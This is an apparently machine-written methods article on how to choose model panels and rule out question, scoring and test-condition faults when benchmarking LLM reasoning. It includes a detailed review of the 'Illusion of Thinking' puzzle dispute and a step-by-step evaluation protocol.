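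*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks the price of AI services adjusted for quality, contains a real case. On a set of 79 chess puzzles taken by 20 models within a narrow ability band, the correlation between raw accuracy and estimated capability was only 0.21. Twenty models is a large panel by the usual standards, so the problem there was the spread rather than the number. (The chess puzzles may also measure something other than general capability, which would lower the correlation too.)

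One can run the formula backwards to estimate the full correlation from a narrow panel. The R Documentation page for the *rangeCorrection* function gives this version as Thorndike Case 2. Using it requires knowing how widely the population is spread, which for language models is a guess. The formula also assumes a straight-line relationship and constant scatter, and a floor effect breaks both assumptions.

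Range restriction makes estimates less stable as well as lower, as *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* points out for employment tests. Small panels of models add to the instability and can make unrelated scores look related. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports that, across seven models, good scores on one safety benchmark went with bad scores on another, with a rank correlation of −0.64. The researchers at first took this for a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. A rough 95% interval for a correlation of −0.64 from seven models runs from −0.94 to +0.22, so the first result was compatible with no relationship.

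Another correlation in the same audit, between a safety measure and a general knowledge test, fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with 20. That drop is harder to explain by chance, because the lower end of the interval around 0.85 is about 0.43. The first nine models were most likely an unusual selection. The audit covers safety benchmarks, but the same arithmetic applies to reasoning benchmarks.

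A benchmark's published separation score depends on the models tested as well as on the benchmark. *Benchmark^2* (2026) scores benchmarks on how well they separate models, and its interval for AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, runs from 0.54 to 1.19. The paper attributes this width to sensitivity to the particular models tested. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites a related finding by Perlitz and colleagues that agreement between benchmarks depends on which models researchers compare, how many, and whether they look at the whole ranking or only the top.

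### Questions kept because models failed them

The quickest way for benchmark makers to find hard questions is to give candidate questions to some models and discard those the models answer correctly. The choice of these models matters a great deal, though it is less visible than the choice of models that later take the test. Three well-known benchmarks used very different filters.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) made *MMLU-Pro* as a harder version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They ran eight models on the original questions and dropped the 5,886 that more than four models answered correctly. All eight models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters. Four were versions of Llama 2, two were versions of Yi-6B, and the other two were Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. If all four Llama 2 models answered a question correctly, only one other model had to do so for the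 question to be dropped.

This filter removed questions that weak models could already answer but left many that strong models could answer. Wang and colleagues also added new questions and raised the number of options from four to ten for most questions. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo grew from about one percentage point on MMLU to nine on MMLU-Pro, although the filter can explain only part of the increase.

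*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) filtered its questions with some of the strongest models of the time. Contributors submitted each question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. Every model had to fail a question with an exact answer, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. After more than 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers, and 2,500 make up the public exam.

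ZeroBench, a 2025 set of 100 questions about images, excluded questions that existing models answered correctly. All 20 models in its evaluation then scored 0%. The questions are difficult, but the zeros result partly from this filtering, so they aren't independent evidence that models can't do the task.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 candidate questions correctly. It fails about 700, and the benchmark maker keeps those. If the maker reports the answers from the filtering run, the model scores 0%, because only its failed attempts were kept. If the maker runs the model again on the same 700 questions, it gets about 210 right, or 30%, because those questions are no harder for it than the ones removed.

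Using more models doesn't fix this. If six such models fail independently, about 118 of the 1,000 questions will get six wrong answers. The all-wrong rate, β, on those questions is 100% in the filtering run, but each model would score about 30% on them if it tried again.

In reality, some questions are much harder for a given model than others. Suppose the model can never solve 500 of the questions and has a 60% chance on each of the rest. It again averages 30% and again fails about 700, but on a second run it solves only about 120 of those, or 17%. A second model that is equally good overall, but whose weaknesses are unrelated to the first model's, scores about 30% on the same 700 questions. Running the filter model again removes the bad luck, but the test is still unfair to it because the maker picked questions that match its particular weaknesses.

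Humanity's Last Exam fits the mixed case. On a fresh run, the filter models scored above zero: 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 8.0% for o1. Phan and colleagues attribute the nonzero scores to randomness in the models' answers and warn that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress." The low scores suggest that most of the original failures were stable, unlike those of the model with a flat 30% chance.

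The exam still separated the two types of model. All four standard models scored between 2.7% and 4.6%, and all four reasoning models scored between 6.6% and 13.4%. This gap held even though the filter used o1, a reasoning model, and did not use Grok 2, a standard model. Comparisons within the reasoning group are less reliable. For example, o3-mini's 13.4% is well above o1's 8.0%, but the filter did not use o3-mini, which also answered only the questions without images.

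### Evidence that such filters distort comparisons

The most systematic study of this problem predates reasoning models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four existing datasets with each of 18 models in turn. They trained many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of random subsets of the questions, removed the questions that the classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process until few such questions remained. They then tested all 18 models on each filtered set.

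Stronger filter models produced harder sets, as intended. On one dataset, where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45% (guessing gives about 33%). The choice of filter also changed the models' ranking. When the filter used the same pretrained model as a model being tested, the tested model never rose in the ranking, and it dropped several places unless it was one of the very weakest, which already ranked at the bottom.

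When scores bunch together just above chance, a few questions can move a model several places, so some of the reshuffling is expected, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. But bunching can't explain why the losses fell so consistently on the model that did the filtering. The size of the effect may not carry over to today's models, because theirs were much smaller, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and were trained separately for each task. The mechanism should still apply, since it depends only on models having different weaknesses.

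For two of the datasets, five people had labelled each question, and stronger filters also kept more of the questions on which those people disagreed. Some of these questions may be subtle and others mislabelled. A filter that selects questions strong models get "wrong" will also select questions whose answer key is wrong, so a benchmark maker should check the surviving questions more closely than the original ones.

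Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting current models' failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Any model that ever makes mistakes would score zero on a test consisting entirely of its own mistakes. A new model can top such a benchmark by making fewer errors than the model used to filter the questions, or by making just as many errors on different questions, because the filter excluded the ones it would get wrong. Filtering also removes questions that test skills the filter model has already mastered, so the remaining questions may not represent the whole task.

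In slides titled *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman extends the last point to people. Anyone could collect the questions that a particular person got wrong and report that the person has no ability. He concludes that the absolute score on such a test is meaningless, and worries that researchers will use it to make models look worse than they are. He still thinks these questions are useful for analysing how models behave and for comparing the robustness of a known set of models.

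That verdict seems a little too strong for benchmarks like Humanity's Last Exam. A model that the makers didn't use to filter the questions can still earn an informative score, and a rise from 3% to 50% would be hard to explain as an artefact. The criticism applies fully to a claim of universal failure based on testing only the models used to filter the questions.

There is also evidence that using models to build a test need not bias it. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), a system that generates tests of secure programming, rebuilt its benchmark with an entirely different set of models. The two versions' rankings of models correlated above 0.9, and neither set of models showed a systematic advantage or disadvantage on the questions it had helped to make. But these models wrote the test material. The problems in the other cases come from keeping questions because models failed them, which *AutoBaxBuilder*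 did not do.

A benchmark maker can check for this bias directly. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, used five model families to choose its questions. It then compared 15 models from those families with three general-purpose models from other families on each of 2,345 questions. Three is a small control group, but the check takes little work, and any benchmark that filters its questions could include such a comparison.

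Benchmark makers can prevent most of the damage with a few precautions. They can filter questions with models that won't appear in the final panel, or at least mark any model that appears in both and report a fresh run for it. They should also filter with more than one type of model. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* reports that BIG-Bench Extra Hard used one general-purpose model and one reasoning model to make its tasks harder, though both were Gemini models. Keeping a random, unfiltered sample of the candidate questions also helps. If the panel's models rank differently on the filtered and unfiltered sets, the filter is the likely reason.

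### One strong model, or many

Panels serve two purposes that need different models. One model that reliably passes a question is enough to refute the claim that all models fail it. If 14 randomly drawn models all fail, up to 19% of the model population could still pass, at 95% confidence. Those models are probably the strongest ones, so it makes sense to test the strongest models first.

The pass has to be repeatable. A model that guesses on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time, but it will be right on four attempts in a row only 0.4% of the time. Two or three strong models from different developers are also better than one, since the six frontier models tested on ActiveVision solved largely different items. Three versions of one flagship model are a poor substitute because related models often share errors.

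Ranking models is more demanding, because showing that a test gives higher scores to better reasoners requires models at many levels of ability, including several close together near the top. If a single strong model passes, the weakness isn't universal, but the model could have passed because of its size, its training data or a leaked answer. Fitting item response theory requires even more models.

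### A sample panel for late 2026

The panel below has 16 entries from 13 models and suits a text-only reasoning test. Models change monthly, so the reasons for including each model matter more than the names, and anyone using the panel should replace each flagship with its latest version.

| Entry | Reason for its place |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | Strong enough to refute a claim that all models fail |
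| Claude Fable 5.1, highest effort | Same role, different developer |
| Strongest current Gemini model, highest effort | Same role, third developer |
| One of these three again, reasoning off or at its lowest setting | Matched pair near the top, and a recent stand-in for a standard model |
| Kimi K3 | Recent model from a fourth developer |
| GLM-5.3 | Recent model from a fifth developer |
| MiniMax M3 | Recent model from a sixth developer |
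| Qwen 3.8-27B | Recent but much smaller |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | Open model with adjustable effort |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | Matched pair for effort |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | Open hybrid model from 2025 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Matched pair for reasoning mode |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | Early reasoning model with a published training method |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | Matched pair for reasoning training |
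| Llama 3.3 70B | Larger standard model from 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Weak anchor |

Besides these models, researchers should test either a group of people or an algorithm, as well as a program that always gives the same answer. In the results, they should mark any models they used to filter the questions.

A model chosen for the test may produce little or no usable data. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles hidden in stories, a content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 it answered. Counting the blocked attempts as failures would have ranked one of the strongest models in the panel last. A short trial run would have revealed the blocking. Claude Opus 5 would have been a better choice for that test because it answered 424 of the 600. Kimi K3 lost 157 attempts to connection failures, which researchers can usually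 fix by retrying.

On a small budget, six entries are still useful: two flagships from different developers at their highest effort, one of those flagships again at its lowest effort, the DeepSeek pair, and Llama 3.1 8B. The first entries to drop are GLM-5.3, MiniMax M3 and Kimi K3, which mainly fill in the upper part of the ranking, followed by the gpt-oss and Qwen3-32B pairs. The remaining six entries can refute a universal claim and give some indication of whether reasoning matters, but they come from only five models and are too few to rank anything with confidence.

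A researcher who has to drop models should drop the flagships last, even though they usually cost the most per question. It is better to give them fewer questions. The researcher can run the cheap models on everything first, then give the flagships every question that no cheap model solved and a random sample of the rest. The cheap models need a second run on the unsolved questions, because their zeros there are partly due to how those questions were selected. The flagships' first answers count in full because they played no part in the selection.

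## Ruling out faults in the questions, the scoring and the test conditions

Even a well-chosen panel of models can score zero for reasons unrelated to the models. The audits of Terminal-Bench and CritPt found faults in large parts of both tests, so anyone who sees a shared failure should check for faults before attributing it to the models. The table lists seven kinds of fault in the order to check them. Faults in the questions come first because rerunning the test can't fix a wrong answer key.

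| Possible fault | How it shows in the results | Quickest check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Almost all models, including the strongest, give the same "wrong" answer | An expert solves the question without seeing the key |
| Ambiguous or unsolvable question | Strong models split between two sensible answers, or reply that there is no solution | A second expert or a solver program tries it |
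| Answer extraction | One model scores far below its usual level, though its replies look right | Someone reads 20 replies marked wrong for each model |
| Output limit | Replies stop early, and scores drop once the correct answer reaches a certain length | Calculate the length of the correct answer and count the cut-off replies |
| Reasoning settings | A strong model writes very little and scores like a standard model | Log the reasoning tokens for every question |
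| Prompt wording | Scores or rankings change when the instructions do | Run a sample with two or three wordings |
| Variation between runs | A model fails different questions each time | Repeat the run |

### Wrong answer keys

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) gives an early example of shared failures, some of which came from faulty questions or answer keys. By October 2024, MMLU-Pro's developers had published the answers of 37 models to its more than 12,000 questions. All 37 models missed the same 160 questions, an all-wrong rate of about 1.3%. Each of these questions had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among them at random, the most popular wrong answer would have attracted about 23% of the models, but its actual share ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100%. On seven questions, 36 or all 37 models chose the same wrong answer. In six of those seven, either the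 answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

The newest models would probably answer some of the other 153 questions correctly, but the method is still useful. An auditor can take the questions that every model got wrong and check them in order of how strongly the models agree, starting with the strongest agreement.

Agreement among models on a different answer doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong. Bradley also gave GPT-4o nine reading questions without the reading passage, 1,200 times each, and on three of them it chose the same incorrect answer more than 99% of the time. Every pair of the 37 models also shared more wrong answers than expected by chance. Because models can consistently give the same wrong answer, a person has to check each disputed question.

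Wrong keys make up a much larger share of the shared failures than of the whole test. Suppose that a share *e* of the questions have wrong keys, that every model misses those, and that every model also misses a share *s* of the sound questions. The faulty share of the all-wrong questions is then:

e / (e + (1 − e)s)

If 5% of the answer keys are wrong and the panel misses 20% of the sound questions, about 21% of the shared failures come from wrong keys. If a stronger panel misses only 2% of the sound questions, that share rises to 72%. Adding the best reasoning models is the right choice, but it gives researchers more reason to check the answer key.

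Humanity's Last Exam was built from questions that models had failed. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/Biology Answers Are Likely Wrong*, FutureHouse (2025), a research organisation that builds AI for science, estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's own team later estimated about 18% for a similar group of subjects. At either rate, a question in these subjects that every model misses should count as suspect until an expert has checked it.

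Wrong answer keys can also hide real failures, because researchers tend to blame bad labels for the last few percent of errors on an easy test. Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguity. The leading models of the time still failed some simple tasks on the cleaned questions, including elementary-school word problems, so some of the errors that had looked like noise were real model failures.

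*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong et al., 2025) uses models' scores to select questions for expert review, since checking thousands by hand is slow. If a single ability explains most of the scores, strong models should answer each question correctly more often than weak ones. The method flags questions that break this pattern. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions were faulty.

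This kind of screening reveals little about questions that every model gets wrong, because the scores on them don't vary, and those are the questions that a claim of universal failure depends on. How often the models give the same wrong answer is a better guide for these questions, and experts should check all of them if there are only a few dozen.

### Ambiguous and unsolvable questions

A question can be unfair even with a carefully checked answer key. If it can be read in two ways, strong models may split between the readings, and the scoring will mark one group wrong. Having two experts answer the question independently will usually reveal the ambiguity. Unsolvable questions are harder to spot, particularly when a program generates them.

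River Crossing is a good example. In this puzzle, *n* actors and their *n* agents must cross a river in a boat that holds *k* people, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. It is natural to assume that adding pairs just makes the puzzle harder. But as Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, it has a solution only if:

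k ≥ 4, or n ≤ 2k − 1

In the river-crossing puzzle, a boat that holds three can get five pairs across but not six. A program that makes the puzzle harder by adding pairs without enlarging the boat will therefore start generating impossible puzzles without warning. A model that correctly answers that there is no solution then scores zero, the same as a model that gives a wrong answer. The designer can prevent this by running a search program on every generated puzzle to confirm that it can be solved, or by accepting "no solution" after checking that it is true.

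### Answer extraction

Most benchmarks use a short program to find the final answer in a model's reply. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) initially used one that looked for the first letter of a multiple-choice answer. It worked badly on models that write a lot before answering. Llama-4-Maverick's scores were off by 26 percentage points, compared with an average of 5 points across the models.

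An error of that size could easily be mistaken for a reasoning weakness in one model. Reasoning models and standard models often set out their answers differently, so a poor extractor can also create a gap between the two types or hide one. Chen had kept the raw replies and could grade them all again with a better program at no extra cost, which is a good reason to always store the replies as well as the scores.

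A low overall rate of unreadable replies can still affect many questions. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) ran 24 models on 500 questions, with four orderings of the options, and scored any reply without a clear answer as wrong. Only 1.3% of the 48,000 replies lacked a clear answer, but they affected 217 questions. Ali was looking for groups of questions that models get right or wrong together. A weak pattern of this kind remained after other corrections, but it was no longer statistically significant when Ali dropped the 217 questions. The unreadable replies may not have caused the pattern, because dropping so many questions also makes any pattern harder to detect. Still, a study of shared failures should report how many questions have at least one unreadable reply, as well as the overall rate.

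### Output limits

Every model has a maximum reply length, and for a reasoning model the limit often includes the chain of thought. Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of *n* disks, shows how quickly an answer can exceed this limit. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving the whole stack to another peg takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens to write, which gives the following answer lengths:

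| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

At 13 disks the answer is longer than this limit allows, so no model could pass, however well it reasoned. At 12 disks the answer fits, but only about 23,000 tokens are left for reasoning.

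A cut-off reply is easy to detect because it ends in the middle of the list. Models also stop early without being cut off. Lawsen cites a rerun of this puzzle in which a model wrote that "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A scoring program records that as a failure to solve the puzzle, and only someone who reads the reply will see that the model stopped to keep it short.

### Reasoning settings

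GPT-5.4's low score on the disguised PlanBench problems probably resulted from a fault of this kind. The number of reasoning tokens is better evidence for ruling out such a fault than the developer's name for the effort setting. The name is not enough, since one model may do more reasoning at "low" effort than another does at "medium".

The effect can be very large even on simple tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then asked them to look up a series of words and keep a running total. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at as few as four steps in one reply. DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

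### Prompt wording

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro on multiplying 7,869 by numbers of increasing length. Pro did better when both had an ordinary prompt. But when Flash was instructed to turn the numbers into polynomials first, so that each digit carried a label for its place, it did better than Pro had with the ordinary prompt. Giving models different prompts can therefore reverse their ranking.

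The order of the answer options can also affect scores. In Ali's study, the small model Llama-3.2-1B answered "A" 81% of the time, so its results looked like knowledge of the questions whose answer was A and gaps everywhere else. Ali moved each correct answer through all four positions and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right every time. A guesser with a fixed preference for some letters has at most a 1 in 256 chance of passing that test. Worked examples in the prompt can also bias the choice of letter, and Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters from the examples.

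### Variation between runs

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) measured how much the same model's mathematics scores can vary. They ran open reasoning models many times, changing only the seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices as it writes. The scores had standard deviations of roughly 5 to 15 percentage points. Scores also changed with the prompt format, the hardware and software, and decoding settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness the model uses. When the researchers retested published methods under a single set-up, the gains from reinforcement learning were modest and far below the original claims.

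Random variation between runs affects short tests most. On AIME, each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard deviation of its score between runs is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 points, so a 5-point lead in one run is poor evidence that one model is better.

A zero on a single question is even weaker evidence. If a model fails a question in all of *m* independent attempts, its chance of success at each attempt could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/m), at 95% confidence. That is 95% after one attempt, 45% after five, 26% after ten and 11% after 25. The attempts also need separate seeds. When Ali used one seed for all the questions in a run, the answers to groups of questions were right or wrong together, which looked like shared gaps in knowledge. The pattern was absent in all 12 sets of runs in which every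 answer had its own seed.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Several of these faults came up together in the best-known argument about whether reasoning models can reason. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (June 2025), reported tests on four puzzles that can be made gradually larger: Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, a version of Blocksworld, and Checker Jumping. In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue pieces start at opposite ends of a row and must swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Simulators checked every move.

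The choice of models was good for its time and included two matched pairs: DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. For some comparisons, the researchers added o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. They gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens.

On the smallest puzzles, the standard versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better, and wrote less. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on the largest, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt made little difference. With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) but failed River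 Crossing with three pairs (11 moves). Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

#### The objections

Lawsen's comment appeared within days. Claude Opus did most of the writing, and Lawsen later said he intended it as satire, according to a quotation in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). Its main objection was nonetheless correct. The Apple group had scored models as failing on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which are impossible to solve.

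The objection about output limits was weaker. In an early version of the comment, Lawsen assumed that models wrote out the complete list of moves at every step of their reasoning, which would use up the 64,000-token limit at six or seven disks. Lawsen corrected this after readers pointed out that they don't. By the corrected estimate, models would reach the limit only at 12 or 13 disks, but most failed before nine. Lawsen then argued that the models were choosing to stop.

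The June 2025 Alignment Forum post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* provides some direct evidence for that. It describes a rerun in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given nine or more disks, called the task too long to do by hand, gave the correct method, and then wrote out a wrong list of moves without working through it. The post argues that writing less on huge puzzles is a sign of good judgement. That seems a fair explanation of the drop in reasoning, but it covers only puzzles of nine disks or more, and the scores had already started to fall with fewer disks.

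Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. The models wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result. Since the program is a standard textbook exercise, this shows that the models knew the method but not that they could carry it out.

#### The reply from Apple

Shojaee and colleagues revised the paper, removing Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs, and defended the rest. They pointed out that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, long before any limit. Setting R1's temperature to zero, which removes the randomness, did not prevent the collapse. R1 then failed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% with normal sampling. In River Crossing, most models already failed with three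 pairs, which is solvable.

The early errors are good evidence against a hard output limit. They are weaker evidence against the explanation that models stopped working out the moves, because a model that writes moves without working them out will also make errors early.

The revised paper also found that providing the method doesn't help on a second puzzle, Checker Jumping. But the method it provided tries every possible move and backs up when it gets stuck, so the model still has to search for the solution. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the model can follow a fixed procedure. Tower of Hanoi tests this much better because the method provided for it determines every move.

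#### Later reruns

The basic result for Tower of Hanoi held up. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test on Claude and DeepSeek models with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no reply reached it. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so long answers were not a problem. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse and began to struggle at four disks, often moving back and forth without progress.

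River Crossing turned out very differently. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, with ten attempts at each. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few solutions exist. It had little trouble with the puzzles that use a boat for two, including the three-pair puzzle that the models in the Apple paper mostly failed. A stronger model passed within months, so even the part of the River Crossing result that Apple defended was not a weakness of all reasoning models.

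To explain why Tower of Hanoi scores fall so suddenly, Sinha and colleagues argue that the models have the right plan, since they follow it correctly for many moves, but make mistakes while carrying it out. If each step is independently correct with probability *p*, a model has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps without a mistake. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small difference in accuracy can determine whether a model solves the eight-disk puzzle.

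Raju and Netrapalli tested this more directly. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 a simple rule for choosing each move and asked for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks relabelled so that memorised solutions would not help. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew. It did not fit a constant, independent error rate, but it did fit a model in which small errors in attention build up until one of them changes the output. The formula has two adjustable numbers: *r*, a noise rate, and *q*, roughly the number of directions in which an error can go. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to:

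accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

With an illustrative *r* of 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Nothing about the model changes at any particular length, even though the curve looks like a collapse. A good fit doesn't prove that the explanation is right, but it means that a sudden drop alone is not evidence that reasoning has broken down.

If slips are the problem, splitting up the work and checking it should help, and it does. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divided the 20-disk puzzle among many separate model calls and completed more than a million moves without a mistake. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that the same approach was less effective on Checker Jumping. The models did nearly every step reliably but repeatedly made the same mistake on a few hard ones, so voting produced the wrong move. When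 the system also looked several moves ahead, o4-mini solved 76% of its runs with 13 pieces of each colour, which takes 195 moves. The hard steps mostly differed between models, which counts against a limit that all models share.

These systems use many calls and additional software, so they don't refute a claim about a single reply. Models probably continued to fail within a single reply for some time. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports sharp drops on nine puzzles with newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. This study deserves less weight than the others, partly because it lists sizes for closed models whose developers have never published them. All of this work predates the flagship models of late 2026.

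#### Which findings survive

| Claim in the original paper | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Models fail River Crossing with six or more pairs | Invalid, because the puzzles have no solution |
| Models fail Tower of Hanoi with 13 or more disks | No evidence about reasoning, because the answer exceeds the limit |
| Early-2025 models collapse at around eight disks | Holds up in reruns without cut-off replies |
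| Reasoning versions beat their standard partners on medium-sized puzzles | Holds up, and none of the objections affects it |
| Models reason less on the largest puzzles | Correct as an observation, but giving up on a tedious task may explain it |
| Providing the method doesn't prevent the collapse | Holds up for Tower of Hanoi, and suggests trouble carrying out steps |
| Reasoning models face a fundamental barrier | Does not follow from the results |

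Shojaee and colleagues could reply that reasoning includes carrying out logical steps reliably. That definition is reasonable, but researchers who use it should say that they are measuring reliability over long sequences. Most readers took the headline to mean that the models could not work out what to do.

### A protocol for comparing reasoning and standard models

The Apple paper also shows why a comparison needs a stated token budget. It gave both versions in each pair the same total number of tokens, so the standard version could make several attempts for each attempt by the reasoning version. This made the two versions roughly equal on MATH-500, an established mathematics test, but the reasoning versions kept a lead on AIME 2024 and a larger one on AIME 2025.

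Suppose a reasoning model solves 60% of questions using 20,000 tokens on each, while a standard model solves 5% using 1,000. The standard model could make 20 attempts at each question with the same number of tokens. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This is comparable to the reasoning model's 60% only if something can pick out the correct attempt. Otherwise, the fair comparison is with the standard model's most common answer, which may well be wrong on every question.

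A small team can follow these steps:

1. **Check the questions.** Have someone who hasn't seen the key answer every question, or run a solver program. Remove or repair any question on which the two disagree.
2. **Do a trial run.** Give about 20 questions to every model and read the replies in full. Correct the extraction program before the main run.
3. **Set the budgets.** Choose two or three limits, such as 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, that include both reasoning and answer. The longest correct answer should take up no more than about a quarter of the smallest limit.
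4. **Run the matched pairs.** Use the same prompt and limits for both members, and follow each developer's recommended decoding settings. Record the tokens that each reply actually used. Repeat a sample of the questions with a second wording.
5. **Repeat everything.** Make at least ten runs with a new seed for every answer, and change the order of any multiple-choice options. If money is short, use fewer questions rather than fewer runs.
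6. **Compare in two ways.** Report the average score for one attempt, then the score when each model spends the same total number of tokens. State whether a checker or a majority vote chose the final answer.
7. **Sort the failures.** Count wrong answers, cut-off replies, refusals and unreadable replies separately for each model.
8. **Audit the shared failures.** Give every question that all models missed to a second expert, starting with those on which the models agree most. Publish the results with and without the questions that the expert rejects.

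With ten runs, 100 questions, one matched pair of models and three token budgets, the protocol needs 6,000 replies, not counting those for the second wording. Most of the cost comes from the reasoning model at the largest budget. A team that can't afford this can drop the middle budget, which cuts the number of replies by a third, and still test whether extra tokens help.

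## Measuring how well the test separates stronger from weaker models

Once the test's faults are repaired, a researcher can check whether stronger models do better on it. The easiest way is to compare models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, where other evidence already suggests which is stronger. A researcher can also estimate how well each question separates stronger models from weaker ones, but that takes many more models than most researchers have.

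### Comparing groups and matched pairs

A score on 100 questions is less precise than it looks. The 95% confidence intervals below use Wilson's method, which works better than the usual textbook formula for scores near zero.

| Score on 100 questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2% to 11% |
| 8% | 4% to 15% |
| 50% | 40% to 60% |

A model that scores 8% leads one that scores 5% by 3 points, but the interval for that lead runs from about −4 to +10, so their true order could easily be reversed. A model that scores 50% leads the 5% model by 45 points, with an interval from 34 to 56. A researcher would need a little over 1,000 questions to detect a true difference between 5% and 8% four times out of five.

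Because both models answer the same questions, it is more efficient to look only at the questions that exactly one of them solves. Suppose one model solves five questions and the other solves the same five plus three more. If the models were equally good, the same model would solve all three extra questions a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a difference. With six extra questions, that chance falls to about 3%. A model therefore has to solve at least six questions to be distinguishable from one that solves none, however long the test is.

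The same approach works for matched pairs. With ten runs per model, the researcher can take the difference between the two models' pass rates on each question, average the differences, and base the interval on how much the differences vary across questions.

Comparing groups of models adds another uncertainty, because a different choice of models might have given a different result. On Humanity's Last Exam, all four reasoning models scored above all four standard models. If the type of model made no difference, one group would rank entirely above the other in 2 of the 70 possible arrangements, or 2.9% of the time. With three models in each group, this would happen in 2 of 20 arrangements, or 10% of the time, so even complete separation between groups that small isn't convincing on rank alone.

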